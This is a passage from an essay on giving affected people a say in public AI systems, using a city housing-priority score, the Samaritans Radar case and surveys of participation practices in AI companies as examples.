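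The conclusion doesn't require the outsider to be an applicant. A court or an independent auditor might be enough, and Laux doesn't argue that affected people should become overseers. But a check works only if somebody uses it. An auditor who hopes for another contract may avoid looking closely, while an applicant with a wrongly low score has a strong reason to complain. Distrust therefore strongly supports a right to challenge the system, but it gives weaker support to a right to run it. It also applies to the applicants, because a panel of them could misuse power too.

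### Interested parties and unrepresentative volunteers

An applicant who helps to oversee the scores has an interest in the result, because she is competing with everyone else on the list. That is a good reason to keep applicants away from their own cases and those of their friends, but not to deny them any say, since on the all-affected principle their interest gives them a claim. The city has interests too, and nobody proposes to exclude it. An applicant can also have fitting intentions despite her interest, because she can want a flat and still want everyone's score to be accurate. Using a group instead of one person reduces the remaining risk, which Laux notes is one reason for having twelve jurors.

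A more serious objection is that the people who come forward may not represent the others affected. Birhane and colleagues write that participation typically leaves out the worst-off, including people with low literacy, no spare time or no useful contacts. Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, writes that educated and tech-savvy participants often dominate projects that claim to speak for a wider community.

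How much this matters depends on why the city involves people. If it wants their knowledge, one unusual volunteer can still prove that the form misleads people. But she is a poor substitute for the man who couldn't read the invitation if the city wants to respect people's right to a say, because he never chose her to speak for him.

The city could draw a panel by lot from the waiting list, pay its members, help them with the reading and replace them each year. A random draw could still leave out small groups. If wheelchair users make up 5% of a long waiting list, a panel of nine will include none of them about 63% of the time (0.95⁹). The city might need to reserve places for some groups or meet them separately. Even an imperfect panel would probably represent applicants better than the caseworker and the analyst, whom no applicant chose.

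### Systems that affect everyone

The housing score affects people other than the applicants, including friends who let them sleep on the sofa, hospital staff who treat people who have slept outside, and taxpayers who pay for the flats. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, "everyone affected" may be most of the world.

Some defenders of the principle accept such consequences. A chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) argues that states now affect so many people abroad that the right to vote should extend well beyond their borders. The critique *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that the principle then can't settle who belongs in the group that decides, which was its original purpose. It adds that if rights to take part rest on people's interests, it isn't obvious why those rights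 should be equal.

Warren can accept the last point, because that account does not require everyone affected to have an equal say. The friend might be able to comment on the scoring rules, while applicants help decide them. Warren thinks the principle becomes absurd only if everyone affected, however slightly, gets a full vote.

The rival *all-subjected principle* gives a say only to people subject to a decision's authority, so applicants would qualify but the friend would not. Warren objects that this doesn't account for powerful effects on people outside that authority. The city doesn't need to settle the dispute, since applicants have a stronger claim than the friend under either principle.

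Giving affected people a say is harder for the developer of a general-purpose language model. It would be more practical to give them a say in particular uses of the model. Applicants could then help decide how the city's chatbot answers them without a worldwide vote on the underlying model, but they could not address faults in that model. In *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026) call this kind of barrier to public influence a "participatory ceiling", a term they take from earlier work.

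### Appeal and the power to stop

People can have a say in an AI system in several ways, which place very different obligations on whoever runs it.

| Form of say | What an applicant can do | What the city then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give her opinion of the scoring system | Listen |
| Evaluation | Test the system and report its faults | Nothing, unless it has promised to respond |
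| Appeal | Contest her own score | Reconsider that score |
| Power to stop | Suspend the system or part of it | Stop using it until agreed conditions are met |

The research institute Data & Society (2023) defines public participation as including decision-making power, which neither consultation nor evaluation provides. Most of the schemes in which affected people evaluated AI systems did not give those people such power.

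A right to appeal obliges the city to act, goes to the person with most at stake, and doesn't require applicants to sit on committees. A sceptic might say that this is enough, but an appeal corrects only the score of the person who makes it. If 200 people sleeping on sofas have scores that are too low, and 20 of them appeal and win, the other 180 keep their wrong scores. Those 180 may include the people with the least time and confidence. Even for those who win, somebody else may have the flat by the time the appeal succeeds.

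The city could meet part of this objection by using each successful appeal to look for everyone else with the same problem. But an applicant can't easily use an appeal to challenge the rule itself. She can show that the system overlooked a hospital stay, but the official who reviews her score will assume that hospital stays ought to count. An appeal therefore goes a long way towards satisfying Laux's demand for checks, but does little to satisfy the claim to a say in how the city ranks people.

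Another sceptical reply is that applicants already have a say because they can vote for the city council. Birhane and colleagues agree that participation can't replace democratic institutions, especially where a public body uses coercion. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, goes further and opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. According to *Public say vs. public sway* (Annand, Garasto and Groves, 2026), one of Himmelreich's concerns is that participation can duplicate existing forms of government and distract from structural reform. *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* answers sceptics in general terms. It accepts that democratising AI may have drawbacks but calls eight common arguments against it misconceptions.

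Voting for the council is a weak safeguard for a few thousand homeless people in a large city, because most voters will never see a housing score. But a permanent veto for the people now on the waiting list would go too far, since they would be deciding for future applicants and for everyone who pays for the flats. Letting the panel suspend the system for, say, 60 days would be easier to defend. The panel would have to give a reason, caseworkers would use the questionnaire in the meantime, and the council would have to vote in public on whether to restart the scores. The panel would need independent advice on what the system does, but judging individual scores would remain the job of a trained overseer, so panel members wouldn't need that skill.

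### Participation without power

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about urban planning, ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". It lets those in charge claim they considered every side while only some benefit.

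Birhane and colleagues show that participation can do harm. In the 1920s, British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs and used the appearance of participation to claim legitimacy. A modern organisation can also collect people's knowledge and keep the benefits for itself. Over 400 volunteers from more than 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages, voting on their own agendas and choosing their own roles. Companies could still use the results for products that do little for people who speak those languages.

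A Māori project in New Zealand guarded against this. In ten days in 2018, the community recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in its language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. It then refused to share the recordings with companies, insisting that any technology built from them must primarily benefit Māori people and that Māori people should build it. The community could enforce its refusal because it held the data. Homeless applicants can't do the same, because the county holds the records behind their scores.

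Sloane and colleagues, whose scheme Lupetti and colleagues summarise, distinguish three kinds of participation in AI:

- *Participation as work* supplies the labour that AI depends on, such as labelling data, often for little or no pay and sometimes without the person's knowledge.
- *Participation as consultation* gathers opinions at particular moments, for instance in a workshop, while the designers keep control.
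- *Participation as justice* involves long-term partnerships that address the causes of harm and give people some power over the result.

If the city paid applicants to correct old records for retraining the system, their participation would be work. If it spent an afternoon discussing the form with them, that would be consultation. A standing panel that could suspend the scores would come closer to justice. Sloane and colleagues call it "participation-washing" to present extractive work or token consultation as something better. Paid data work can be respectable, but the city shouldn't cite it as proof that applicants agreed to the system.

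One test of participants' power is whether they can conclude that nobody should build the system. Bondre thinks even well-designed projects struggle with this, because funding, deadlines and careers depend on delivering something technical. In research on job placement in Danish municipalities, data scientists started from the idea of an algorithm to profile individuals, but the caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how the organisation worked. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* draws on related research to argue that control over how to frame a problem is itself a form of power.

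Before it signs a contract, the city could ask applicants whether it should score people at all, and give them a chance to refuse. It could pay the facilitators the same whatever the answer. Refusal wouldn't necessarily be right, since a good score might help someone too ill to argue for himself. But if the city has already bought the software, it should admit that it is only asking how to use it.

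### Samaritans Radar

In Britain, affected people helped to end a system that was already running. In late October 2014 Samaritans, a charity that supports people in emotional distress, launched Radar, a tool for spotting signs of distress on Twitter. By default, it searched the tweets of everyone a user followed for phrases such as "I hate myself". When it found one, it emailed the user a link to the tweet and advice on what to do. Responsible Data reports that some people praised the idea, but many in the UK's mental health community reacted strongly against it. The charity suspended Radar nine days after launch. Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015) reported the final closure the following March.

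Samaritans lists the objections to Radar in its account. Radar monitored people's tweets without notifying them or asking for their consent. They might censor themselves, which would make Twitter less safe for people seeking support there, and bullies could use the alerts to find someone at a low point. According to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*, some said the app made people with mental health problems feel more vulnerable.

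The warnings about bullies and self-censorship were predictions about what the tool would do, and the charity could have heard them earlier by asking the right people. But the objection about consent would have applied even if Radar had recognised every crisis correctly and no bully had ever used it.

People with lived experience of mental illness didn't all agree about Samaritans Radar. HuffPost UK's *Why the Samaritans Were the Worst Possible People to Run Samaritans Radar* describes Ant Meads, a young man with depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder who sometimes used Twitter to call for help and would have welcomed an automatic alert to his friends. The article calls him one of the few people with direct experience of mental illness to support Radar publicly. A version that monitored only people who opted in could have helped him and met the objection about consent.

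The critics had no formal power over Radar. They probably succeeded because there were many of them, they objected publicly, and a charity like Samaritans depends on the trust of people in distress. A welfare office could more easily have ignored them. In the apology quoted by Annand and colleagues, the charity said it had learned to consult more widely than it had while developing Radar. Wider consultation would very likely have revealed the problems sooner, but the people whose tweets Radar searched also needed a way to refuse.

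### Participation in AI companies

Evidence from inside AI companies is limited. *Going public* (Groves, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, is based on interviews with nine people who worked on public participation in commercial AI laboratories and three outside experts. The practitioners saw participation as a way to make technology beneficial and to support their company's mission. But they used it only occasionally, with no shared terms or standards. It took a lot of resources, managers often had other priorities, and commercial secrecy limited what practitioners could do. Some felt cut off from the teams building the products. Participation was even harder for general-purpose models, which have no single clear use.

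One of Groves's examples is a citizens' jury that Google DeepMind and the Royal Society of Arts convened in 2018. They asked members of the public under what conditions, if any, organisations should use automated decision systems. The jury could answer that organisations should never use them, but Groves found no clear process by which the jury's views would affect DeepMind's research.

The interviews are now old, and twelve people could not represent the whole industry, but later accounts suggest that the basic difficulty has persisted. Lupetti and colleagues wrote in 2026 that participation still tends to be short-term and consultative, though they were introducing a conference panel, not reporting a new survey. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics* describes a growing recognition, shared by employees of technology companies, that they shouldn't decide alone what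 counts as acceptable behaviour by an AI system. Many red-teaming exercises therefore invite the public to write prompts or judge harmful outputs, which includes more people in evaluation but does not give them a role in oversight.

### Lived experience literacy

Organisations often respond to the difficulties of participation by teaching the public about AI. Annand and colleagues argue in *Big Data & Society* that the people who build AI also have something to learn, which they call *lived experience literacy*. It is the capacity to recognise first-hand experience as legitimate expertise, to interpret it and to act on it. Participatory AI gives people opportunities to contribute, and technologists need lived experience literacy to use those opportunities well.

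A developer with this literacy would be wary of training a model to predict what applicants want and consulting it instead of the applicants. Annand and colleagues consider such substitutes deeply flawed because they turn complicated and disputed experiences into fixed variables. The developer would also treat "no" or "not like this" as useful knowledge and would sometimes recognise that it is right to step back.

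Annand and colleagues suggest teaching engineers about different research traditions and using methods such as Theatre of the Oppressed, a form of participatory drama, to encourage critical reflection. They also suggest that employers reward the slow work of building relationships with communities, and that funders reward teams that change direction, slow down or decide not to deploy a system. The funding suggestion directly addresses Bondre's worry, because a team that earns nothing from a cancelled project has a strong reason to ignore objections.

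Annand and colleagues' proposal is a commentary, and they hope future research will test ways of building this literacy. Researchers could train one of two groups of developers, then give both groups the same recorded interviews with applicants and compare which faults each group found and fixed. Annand and colleagues also want technologists to value lived experience as much as technical and academic knowledge. That seems right as a rule about whom to take seriously, but lived experience can't settle some questions, such as how many scores the tick-box distorts.

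Under their definition, technologists listen and also commit to sharing power, but a developer can share only the power she has. She may understand why applicants want to suspend a question and still need her manager's permission to suspend it. She may also leave, and her replacement may not care. The city should want developers like her, but it should write the applicants' power to suspend the scores into its rules so that they keep it after she leaves.
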